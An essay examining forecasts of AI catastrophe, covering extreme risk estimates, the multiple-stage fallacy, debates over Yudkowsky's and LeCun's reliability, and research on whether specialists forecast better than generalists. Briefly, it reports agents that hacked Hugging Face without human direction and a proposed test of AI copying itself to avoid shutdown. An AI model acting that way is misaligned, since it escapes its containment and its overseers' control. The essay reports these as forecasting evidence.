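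In Paris in September, LeCun called language models very limited and said they were not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). If he is right, AGI may come later than people who rely on language models expect. But LeCun runs a company, AMI Labs, and promotes a different design that he thinks is more promising. His reassurance about the danger would have to hold even if his own research succeeded, so the limits of language models can't be the whole case for it.

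Few well-known people give numbers as extreme as these positions suggest. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of the chance of catastrophe: 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei and 10–20% from Hinton. Hinton calls such figures wild guesses. LeCun agrees that any number is a guess, but thinks catastrophe is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". The figures cover different events, since some people count only extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

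Headlines can also make a sceptic sound more certain than he is. *Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview with the machine-learning pioneer, ran under a headline calling superintelligence science fiction. But when Cerf suggested that Jordan considered the concept absurd, Jordan replied, "Not absurd".

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Suppose an argument implies that an outcome is 99.9% likely, but you think there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If it is, you would give the outcome a 50% chance. Your overall probability is then:

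0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.949

Suppose you are 90% sure that an argument for a near-certain forecast is sound, and would put the probability at 50% if it weren't. Your overall probability is then about 95%. It would still be about 95% if the argument implied complete certainty, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the argument is sound. With the same 50% fallback, you would have to be about 98% sure of the argument to reach 99%. To reach Yampolskiy's 99.99%, you could allow at most a 1 in 5,000 chance that the argument is unsound.

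Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this point about very small risks in 2008. In a forum discussion started by AGB, Max Daniel illustrates it with a coin. A fair coin has about a one in a billion chance of landing heads 30 times in a row, but the chance that a stranger's coin is rigged is much higher than that. If one such coin in 10,000 always lands heads, the chance of 30 heads is about one in 10,000, and the calculation for a fair coin hardly affects it.

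Sceptics also have to allow for the chance that their argument is wrong. If a sceptic has an argument that the risk of catastrophe is 0.01%, but is 90% confident in that argument and would otherwise estimate 5%, their overall estimate should be about 0.5%, which is fifty times higher than 0.01%.

However, these results depend heavily on the fallback, and 50% is not necessarily the right fallback when an argument is flawed. A sceptic may think that catastrophe would still be very unlikely even if their main argument failed. Pessimists can argue that if AI researchers are wrong about how the first superhuman system will behave, they are less likely to control it, just as a company is not safer because its security engineers misunderstand its software. With a fallback of 90%, the overall probability in the first example is almost 99%.

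A pessimist can accept that reply and still expect some helpful surprises, such as strict regulation or a breakthrough in safety research. Forecasters have to judge how much those should lower the estimate. They can therefore justify near-certainty despite the risk of model error, but only with both a strong argument and a good reason to expect the same outcome if that argument fails.

### Multiplying the steps

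According to a review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on three questions they have not settled: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Critics often turn such questions into a list of steps and multiply their probabilities. If a catastrophe requires five steps and each has an 80% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

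In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of the stages leading to it. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 2% chance. Even odds at each stage give 1.6%, or about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had survived four of the stages in Silver's forecast. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an Arbital article, calculates that Silver's method then gave him a 25% chance, with two stages left at 50% each. Prediction markets gave him 75%, according to another copy of the article. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than Silver had assumed, so his chance of surviving the fifth should be higher too. The article concedes that a low probability might still have been reasonable in August,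 since Trump's success surprised many people.

The five steps to catastrophe may be linked in the same way. If a single fact, such as how hard AI is to control, determines all of them, then either all five happen or none do, and their combined probability is 80% instead of 33%. A list can also include unnecessary steps, because catastrophe could happen by another route. Many people are also reluctant to give any step 99%, so a longer list almost automatically produces a lower estimate.

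Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is correct if each probability assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. Calling every such calculation a fallacy would let pessimists dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it.

They can also make the opposite mistake, which *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes. If someone lists five ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and gives each an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one is 67%. The probabilities in the two examples are complementary, so a critic can reach 33% and a pessimist 67% just by choosing whether to list things that must all go wrong for a catastrophe to happen or things that must all go right to prevent one.

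In the discussion AGB started, one commenter gives an extreme example of how listing requirements can make both long survival and imminent extinction sound nearly impossible. To survive for a billion years, humanity must survive each one of them, and for humanity to go extinct next year, billions of people must die. Neither list justifies an extreme probability, because one cause could make every item on it come true.

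Bengio offers a more careful calculation. He asks readers for four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier statements it depends on. One is the chance that existing defences would protect us if a dangerous AI had already been built and had harmful goals. His formula also combines two alternative ways for such an AI to become dangerous, so it allows for more than one route to catastrophe. Readers still have to estimate the four probabilities themselves, but they can use the formula to find which one they disagree about.

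### Base rates and first attempts

No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so a forecaster who relies on base rates will start with a probability near zero. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be alive to record it if one had. Forecasters can also start from other facts about history, and different facts lead to very different estimates. In a project described below, participants who worried about AI started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. Sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly.

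Two people debate near-certain forecasts in *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, where P(doom) means the chance of an AI catastrophe. One trusts superforecasters because they have a record of turning vague considerations into accurate probabilities. The other suspects that ignoring unprecedented disasters improves a forecaster's score until one happens. He points out that anyone who extrapolated the power of chemical explosives would have missed nuclear weapons. The first replies that this problem would disqualify superforecasters only if practice at forecasting made people worse at long-range questions, which he finds implausible.

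Pessimists also point out that some undertakings fail by default. Engineers expect a new bridge to stand because they have built thousands, but new software usually fails the first time someone runs it, and many new rockets fail on their first launch. A forecaster can be 95% sure that a complicated new program will have a bug without knowing what the bug will be. Similarly, someone who predicted in February 2020 that covid would probably be a disaster could have been right even if they got most of the details wrong.

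The two sides disagree about whether controlling superhuman AI is more like building a bridge or launching a rocket for the first time. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that there will be no second attempt. LeCun expects gradual progress, which would give engineers many chances to find and fix mistakes. Uncertainty about the future doesn't by itself favour either side.

Near-certainty also needs strong evidence, and the researcher Mark Xu argues in his essay *Strong Evidence is Common* that people get it all the time. Before he introduces himself to a stranger, the odds that his name is Mark Xu might be one in a million from the stranger's point of view. Afterwards, the stranger would happily bet on it at 20 to 1, so the introduction has changed the odds by a factor of 20 million.

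The same arithmetic makes high estimates of AI risk look less strange. A person who starts at one in a million and reaches 10% has already accepted evidence that changes the odds about 110,000-fold. Going from 10% to 90% requires only a further 81-fold change. So it is odd to accept a 10% risk of extinction as reasonable but reject 90% simply because it is extreme. But going from 90% to 99.99% requires a further change of about 1,100-fold.

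Xu's example of trusting people's introductions doesn't show that anyone has equally strong evidence about AI. We trust introductions because we have heard thousands of them and almost all were true. We have no similar record of civilisations building superintelligence, so we don't know how often a persuasive argument about the result is correct.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's record

Ben Garfinkel argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates more weight than those of other smart people who have spent a lot of time on the subject. He gives six examples of what he considers Yudkowsky's overconfidence. His argument is relevant to readers who find the arguments about timelines inconclusive and may want to defer to someone who has thought about them for decades.

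In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology powerful enough to destroy the world would arrive "no later than 2010", and he thought its deliberate misuse was virtually certain. In 2001 he apparently expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a discovery that let their AI rewrite itself and rapidly become superintelligent. Hanson put more emphasis on computing power and data, and AI progress since has depended on huge amounts of both.

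Garfinkel's other examples are easier to dispute. He thinks Yudkowsky treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive even though they had important gaps, and relied on a mathematical argument about rational agents that later critics found weak. He also thinks Yudkowsky never publicly took his earlier mistakes into account.

Garfinkel admits that he cherry-picked the examples, so they can't show how often Yudkowsky is wrong. He also thought there was about a 50% chance he would later want to correct something in the post. Hanson made mistakes in the same debate, such as praising Cyc, an AI project that now looks like a dead end. After the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not given enough support for his main claim about deference. Yudkowsky's wrong predictions about nanotechnology and his team's AI still matter because, like his current position, they were dramatic, confident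 forecasts about a new technology.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected strongly, arguing that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who develops new ideas, and that people who never make bold claims look reliable only because nobody can list their failures. He considered Yudkowsky most useful as a guide to which ideas to take seriously. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was unusually innovative, but replied that being innovative is different from giving reliable probabilities.

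Ngo also thought the exact numbers rarely affect decisions. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000 if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone anyway, but in more than half of futures if that chance is below 50%. A charity choosing between pandemic prevention and AI safety would therefore care a lot about the number.

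Ngo and Shah disagreed, but both thought Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. Ngo wanted people to correct for this and then give Yudkowsky's worldview considerable weight. That may be good advice for choosing research projects, but it means one of Yudkowsky's strongest defenders in the discussion wouldn't use his probabilities without adjusting them. A fair comparison would examine LeCun's past predictions in the same way, including the ones that came true.

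### Whether governments should use these probabilities

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both sides' probabilities, at least as a basis for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for the risk of extinction from AI.

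Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, or by calculating from a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate how often a catastrophic asteroid impact will occur because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can apply physics. Neither method works for human extinction caused by AI, because no past event is similar enough and nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the chance of such an extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%, and the superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

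Even if a forecaster has a good record on other questions, we can't use their overall score to tell whether a 1% estimate should have been one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other forecaster is better using the log score, and around a trillion using the Brier score.

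They also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who already fear AI are more likely to study its risks or take up forecasting. They find the arguments that the estimates are too low less persuasive, and don't discuss them because they think the burden of proof is on people who want to restrict others' freedom. They conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible.

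The best answer, from a reader's comment below the essay, is that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, or that, as they also claim, restrictions would probably increase the risk. If governments should choose policies that work when the risk is negligible, they should also check how those policies would work when it is high. A government that does nothing is still relying on a judgement about the risk, even if no official has stated a probability.

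Another reader raised the more practical problem that a government can't tell from a probability of catastrophe how much a particular law would reduce it. For asteroids, officials can compare the danger with and without a deflection mission. For AI, it is hard to say what "no safety work" would look like, because companies already try to make their products do what users want.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case against putting a figure such as 10% into a cost-benefit calculation as if someone had measured it, though they think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful. Their argument applies equally to confident sceptics, because a track record that can't distinguish a probability of 1% from one in a million can't justify "zero concerns" either.

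### An attempt to settle the disagreement

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could bring the two sides closer to agreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people with very different views of the danger. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote forecasts and debated online and in video calls.

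| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on the project | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

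"Existential catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years. The gap narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, but not necessarily because of the debate. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had started to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

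The two groups almost agreed on whether very capable AI would exist by 2100, so that doesn't explain their disagreement about catastrophe. They differed on how soon AI would far surpass humans, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked the participants to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown on its own. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations, while a negative result would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have gone years without developing an ability they feared. The participants' answers implied that resolving this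 question would, on average, reduce the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about economic effects and progress in most AI capabilities mattered less.

The average is small partly because each person mostly expects the result that wouldn't surprise them. To show how much the more useful questions could matter, the researchers describe a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and gives some warning sign a 20% chance of appearing. If it appeared, she would more than triple her estimate to 3.4%, which is still far below 20%. If it didn't, she would lower her estimate to 0.4%.

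The institute chose participants because they disagreed, so the medians don't represent superforecasters or AI experts in general. Even with a median of 0.12%, many sceptics found their own estimates worryingly high, and one thought a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance.

An event that looks like a clear test beforehand may not resolve much of the disagreement either. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without human direction. People who worry about losing control of AI could easily treat this as the demonstration sceptics had asked for. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what people asked, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. The incident can fit both views because neither side had committed in advance to what it would show.

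### When near-certainty is reasonable

Near-certainty is reasonable when being wrong would require something much stranger than a mistake in one argument. Max Daniel gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared would destroy the world. That could happen only if physicists were wrong about fundamental physics. Neither human extinction by AI nor a safe future with superintelligence would require anything that strange.

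Near-certainty is also easier to justify about detailed claims and short periods. Someone can be 99.9% sure that a particular company won't announce AGI next Tuesday, because so many other things could happen instead. "AI will kill everyone" and "AI will never take over" are much simpler claims about longer periods, so near-certainty about either requires specific evidence that the alternatives are extremely unlikely.

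Yudkowsky and Soares are right not to be confident about the date, but their confidence about the outcome is harder to defend. To justify it, they would need to be almost sure of their answers to all three of Lawfare's questions, or to show that humanity would die even if some of those answers were wrong. Someone who finds most of their arguments convincing could reasonably reach 80% or 90%, but Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves almost no room for an unnoticed mistake.

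LeCun's argument from gradual progress has a similar gap. Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover less likely, but people could also lose control gradually by handing more and more decisions to systems they don't understand. A low estimate can be reasonable if it includes the chance that his view of how AI will develop is wrong. His claim about language models would be easier to test if he named a task they won't be able to do by a certain year and gave a probability.

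## Whether expertise in one field improves forecasts in another

Yann LeCun knows more than almost anyone about how neural networks learn, but whether people gradually lose control of AI also depends on how companies, armies and governments behave. Neither he nor most of the AI researchers who disagree with him trained to study those institutions. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgment on a field where they lack expertise, and he thinks they should be less confident when they do it. Psychologists have found that people sometimes forecast no worse outside their own field than within it.

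### Questions that need several fields

Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the example of Linus Pauling, a chemist who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for campaigning against nuclear weapons. Pauling later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested the claims and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

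Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than an academic discipline. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions responsibly and enough skill to interpret that evidence well. Experts can still be wrong. Isaac Newton was an expert on the physics of his day, even though many of his views were mistaken.

Pauling's mistake is easy to recognise because medicine is clearly a different field from chemistry. Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from several fields. For example, palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs. A geologist who announces the cause with great confidence is probably relying on at least one field that she doesn't know well.

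When AGI will arrive is also a hybridized question. A forecaster needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, how many chips factories can make, how long investors will keep paying for them, and what people in ordinary jobs do all day. If the forecast allows for war or regulation, the forecaster also needs to understand politics. A machine-learning researcher, economist or superforecaster who gives a date is therefore trespassing to some extent.

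Ballantyne objects to experts holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions. He thinks they usually have two reasonable options. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when scientists claimed to have discovered that free will is an illusion, or they can be confident only about narrower questions within their own. Experts can also make a conditional claim, such as "if the economists are right about investment, then this will follow". Similarly, the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, which leaves many of the political questions to other people.

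### Why experts don't notice that they have left their field

Experts could defend trespassing by saying that the other field has nothing useful to contribute, or that their own evidence already settles the question. Ballantyne accepts that this is sometimes true, since nobody needs to train as an astrologer before rejecting astrology. But people often dismiss a field because they know little about it. And anyone who claims their evidence settles a question would need to explain why other experts are still arguing about it.

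Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that an expert's skills carry over to the new field. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century and found that skills carry over best between similar situations. In a 1908 experiment, which other researchers repeated in 1941, boys fired at an underwater target. Those who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth.

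People are much worse at applying what they know when the new field is further from their own. In one experiment, people who had solved a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same puzzle when it was about warfare. In another, Brazilian children who could do sums while selling corn and peanuts in the street could not solve similar problems with pencil and paper at school.

People also use skills where they don't apply. Experimenters asked middle-school students how old a ship's captain is if there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on board, and about three-quarters gave a number. One student who answered 36 explained that the question was easy because he only had to add. An expert who applies a favourite model to an unfamiliar subject may be making the same mistake.

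Superforecasters depend on this transfer more than anyone, because their main qualification for forecasting AI is skill at forecasting other things. In 80,000 Hours' *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, Tetlock says that training in calibration carries over only modestly from one subject to another. Someone who has learned to judge poker hands well may not be much better at judging the effects of rising interest rates. He advises people to practise on questions close to the ones they care about.

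Experts who make judgements outside their field often don't realise how little they know. Ballantyne cites the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject tend to lack the knowledge they would need to recognise this. Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning found that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were more likely to claim familiarity with invented terms presented as part of it. This suggests that feeling knowledgeable is a poor way for experts to check where their knowledge ends. The finding doesn't show that experts in one field claim false knowledge of another, because it concerns subjects people thought they knew.

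Ballantyne concludes that experts who realise they are trespassing on another field should usually lower their confidence, but he sets aside the question of how much. We can't work that out from his examples, because he picked people who had gone wrong, and most of the experiments he describes were about children or puzzles. In *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf* (2018), Ballantyne and Dunning say researchers still need to study how often people trespass and whether they do so "out of wisdom or its opposite".

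### Authority and the value of outsiders

Ballantyne's argument applies most directly to experts who know they are trespassing, and Pauling apparently didn't. DiPaolo (2021), in *What's wrong with epistemic trespassing?*, looks for an explanation that also covers people who never admit it. He argues that trespassing is wrong because it abuses an expert's authority and neglects how vulnerable non-experts are. Listeners trust a famous scientist because of work they can't evaluate, and they may not be able to tell when the scientist is discussing a subject that work doesn't cover.

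On this view, an expert who makes a forecast outside their own field can do something wrong even if the forecast turns out to be right. For example, when a Turing Award winner tells a parliament how AI will affect employment, the award gives the forecast undeserved weight. The speaker could avoid most of the problem by saying which parts come from AI research and which are an educated layperson's guesses.

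The economics writer Noah Smith is much more sympathetic to trespassers. In his Noahpinion post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, he asks who decides where a field's boundaries are. Usually it is a community of people who recognise one another as experts. That works well in chemistry, where real experts can reliably make things happen that cranks can't, but a community can also claim a subject without having much expertise in it, which Smith calls epistemic squatting. One of his examples is a school of macroeconomists who cited each other's work and won Nobel Prizes for models that, in his view, bore little resemblance to reality.

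People who forecast AI full time could be claiming expertise they don't have. They read and cite each other, and nobody can yet show that they know when AGI will arrive. The same could be true of academics who insist that only published AI researchers are qualified to comment.

Smith also argues that outsiders bring new ideas, force established experts to improve and feel less pressure to agree with those experts. He describes a study in which roofers, carpenters and inline skaters suggested ways to make people more willing to wear uncomfortable safety gear. Each group had more novel ideas for the other groups' problems than for its own. He credits the journalist Zeynep Tufekci with correcting official advice on masks early in the covid pandemic, though he admits that other outsiders spread dangerous nonsense about the virus and vaccines.

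These benefits are real, but most come from proposing ideas, not from estimating how likely the ideas are to be right. The safety-gear study measured novelty, and a forecaster with novel ideas can still give poor probabilities. We also remember Tufekci because she was right. To know whether outsiders generally forecast well, we would also need to count the ones who were wrong.

Ballantyne's article describes several experiments on transfer besides the shooting experiment, so Smith is unfair to say that Ballantyne offers little other evidence about it. Ballantyne also doesn't object to outsiders investigating a question, so he could welcome much of what Smith's outsiders did.

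Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, take a position between the two. They think that trespassers have relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that this isn't enough to justify trespassing. The trespasser must also know when and to whom to defer, which means taking the field's opinions and the shape of its debates very seriously.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* gives the example of an expert on the evolution of viruses, who will usually be unable to judge whether the benefits of a lockdown outweigh its costs. It then argues that people who aren't scientists have a very similar problem when they choose between experts who disagree. They might trust one expert over another because the other has a financial interest, but without special knowledge they can't reliably tell whose interests are more compromising.

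That is a fair warning to anyone who dismisses AI companies' forecasts because the companies need investors, or a critic's forecasts because he is promoting a rival technology. Outsiders can more easily assess a record of scored forecasts, though someone still has to judge whether the questions were hard and relevant.

### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock began running forecasting tournaments in the mid-1980s and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He asked political experts to give probabilities for events inside and outside their specialities. Most of these events would be settled within one, three or five years. He compared the experts' accuracy with that of simple rules, such as assuming that events would happen as often as they had in the past.

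Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the book's major finding was that political experts are seriously overconfident. When they were 90% confident that something would happen, it happened only about 70% of the time. An expert with that record gets an average Brier score of 0.25 on those forecasts (0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9²), the same as if they had said 50% every time. Saying 70% would have given them a better score of 0.21.

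Specialists also struggled to beat experts from other fields. Tetlock and colleagues say the specialists had trouble beating base rates too, when forecasting changes of leader, changes of policy and the state of the economy. But they complain that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts had done by claiming the book showed they were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The people who matched the specialists were experts themselves, so the result suggests that deep knowledge of a subject adds little to a good general understanding of politics, not that knowledge is useless.

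The British politician Michael Gove used the book to support his view that Britain had had enough of experts who warned about leaving the European Union. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this was a dangerous misreading. He thinks political experts are very good at asking questions and imagining possible futures, even though they aren't very good at forecasting which will happen.

A forecaster's style of thinking was also related to accuracy. Tetlock took the terms "fox" and "hedgehog" from an ancient Greek saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs explain most events with a single theory, such as socialism, free markets or approaching environmental collapse. Foxes combine many ideas and distrust big ones. On average, the hedgehogs were noticeably worse forecasters. They were also more likely to appear on television, because a confident prediction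 of a coup is more exciting than a list of reasons why little will change.

We should therefore be suspicious of AI commentators who explain everything with one theory, such as that language models can't reason or that more computing power will solve every problem. But Tetlock's result is an average across political forecasts, and someone with one theory can have the right one. People who believed strongly in the power of more computing would have expected the rapid improvement on benchmarks after 2022, which most participants in that year's forecasting tournament did not predict.

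### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

A small side project from the same research lets us compare specialists with other forecasters over a much longer period. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders and regions breaking away. By 2022 all the outcomes were known, and Tetlock and colleagues scored the forecasts.

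The samples were very small. Four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 specialized in nuclear weapons. Of the 34 in 1997, 11 specialized in nuclear weapons and nine in borders and secession. Tetlock identified specialists from people's own descriptions of their careers and publications. The non-specialists were well-educated generalists rather than ordinary members of the public.

| Forecasters | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
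|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.046 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.057 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.097 | 0.002 | 0.033 |
| Borders: others | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.038 |

The nuclear specialists were clearly better than the others, almost entirely because they were better at telling the countries that would get the bomb from those that wouldn't. On borders, the specialists scored slightly worse than everyone else, but the difference could be due to chance. As forecasts reached further into the future, errors also grew two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons.

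Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that make their own subject important. The nuclear specialists did overestimate how far nuclear weapons would spread, but by less than non-specialists did. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring the weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. The specialists' forecasts for different periods were also more consistent with each other.

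However, only three of the countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists had few chances to show they could spot one. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in multiples of 10%, and 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they made success more likely by asking easy questions about a calm period of history. I think the study is good evidence that specialists can sometimes forecast better than generalists decades ahead, but it doesn't show how often they do.

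The researchers also checked whether the results would change if history had gone differently. If Iran had built a nuclear weapon, the specialists' advantage would have been slightly larger. But in 1997 the specialists gave a nuclear attack within ten years a 5% chance, while the others gave it 13%. The specialists scored better because no attack happened. If one had happened in those ten years, they would have scored worse, with an average Brier score of 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others.

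Years without a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe therefore help little in deciding which experts on those risks to trust. The specialists also gave nearly the same chance of a nuclear attack within 100 years as the others did, 40% compared with 42%.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

In 2011 an American intelligence research agency started a series of much larger forecasting tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, did so well that people began to say superforecasters were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts with access to secret information. If that were true, it would be strong evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject.

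In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin traced the claim to a study by Goldstein and colleagues and found that the study didn't support it. The winner in the study was the project's best method of combining forecasts, which used forecasts from thousands of ordinary participants as well as a few dozen superforecasters. The method gave more weight to people with a good record, relevant expertise or a promising psychological profile, and then moved the combined forecast closer to 0 or 1.

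The analysts' forecasts, by contrast, came from an internal prediction market, where participants bet on events and the prices served as probabilities. Few people seem to have traded on it. The project's forecasters did about as well as the analysts when they also used a prediction market, and the simple average of the project's forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' result. Much of the famous 30% advantage therefore came from how the researchers combined the forecasts rather than from who made them.

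Leech and Yagudin also made a mistake in the first version of their post, where they wrote that superforecasters had beaten the analysts. They had reason to believe this because members of Tetlock's team had written the same in an article. Leech and Yagudin corrected the post after a reader pointed out that the data didn't include a group made up only of superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst.

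It isn't clear that the analysts were forecasting within their specialties. One reader noted that they chose which questions to answer, so an expert on the Horn of Africa might have been guessing the price of the rouble. Much of the information about their prediction market is secret, so outsiders can't check how often analysts answered questions in their own fields.

Leech and Yagudin found surprisingly few studies that directly compare forecasters with experts. In the best one, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well, and in an unpublished extension of it, the forecasters had an advantage of about 3%. A scientist who commented on Smith's article had the impression of a much larger gap, writing that smart generalists had repeatedly "routed" the public health experts during covid.

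### Social scientists in the first year of covid

The Forecasting Collaborative (2023), in *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, tested researchers on subjects that social scientists commonly study. In spring 2020 it gave 86 teams more than three years of monthly American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias, and asked them to forecast each measure for the next 12 months. A sample of 802 members of the public did the same task with the same data.

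Overall, the social scientists were no more accurate than the public. They did significantly better on four of the 12 measures, but the evidence of a difference was substantial only for life satisfaction. Their forecasts were also compared with those from three simple statistical rules, such as extending a straight line through past data. They beat all three on only one measure, people's stated bias about gender and careers.

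Six months later, the organisers ran a second tournament with newer data and 120 teams. This time the scientists beat all three rules on five measures, but on political polarization their errors were about twice as large as those of a straight-line forecast. Only one of the top performers from the first tournament was among the winners of the second, so luck probably played a large part in who came first.

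The tournament was a hard test because it covered the first year of a pandemic. It also removed one of experts' usual advantages, since everyone saw the same past data. But a theory of human behaviour should be most useful when conditions change and straight-line extrapolation fails, and the scientists' theories didn't help much on most of the measures. PsyPost's *Mega project raises questions about psychological scientists' accuracy in predicting societal change* (2023) describes a companion study that also found shortcomings in psychologists' predictions. One of its researchers said the scientists were at least more aware of how uncertain such predictions are.

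Within the group, scientists were more accurate when they had published on the measure they were forecasting, when their team combined several disciplines, and when they used past data and simple models. These are only correlations, but they fit Ballantyne's advice to work with people from the other fields a question needs. They also suggest that "social scientist" is too broad a category. Someone who studies racial bias may be an outsider when forecasting life satisfaction, even though both subjects belong to psychology.

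### Where expertise should help

In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough for the same signs to keep predicting the same results. The expert must also have had enough practice, with prompt feedback, to learn those signs.

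A weather forecaster meets both conditions, because weather follows physical patterns and she finds out the next day whether it rained. Fund managers get feedback just as quickly, but as the Forecasting Collaborative notes, they don't beat the stock market. Other investors act on any pattern they notice, which tends to make it disappear.

Political experts usually lack both regular patterns to learn from and quick, clear feedback. Wars differ too much from one another, as do elections, and a person who predicts a coup within five years may have changed jobs before the five years are over. Feedback is also often ambiguous, and an expert whose predicted coup didn't happen can say that it nearly did.

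The nuclear specialists' results are harder to explain, because new nuclear powers are so rare that nobody gets much practice at predicting them. But Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, and a specialist can also reason from facts about what a country must do to build a bomb. It needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and building the equipment to produce either usually takes years. Someone who knows how far each country has got can rule many of them out. Border changes may depend more on sudden political decisions with fewer early signs, though Tetlock and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

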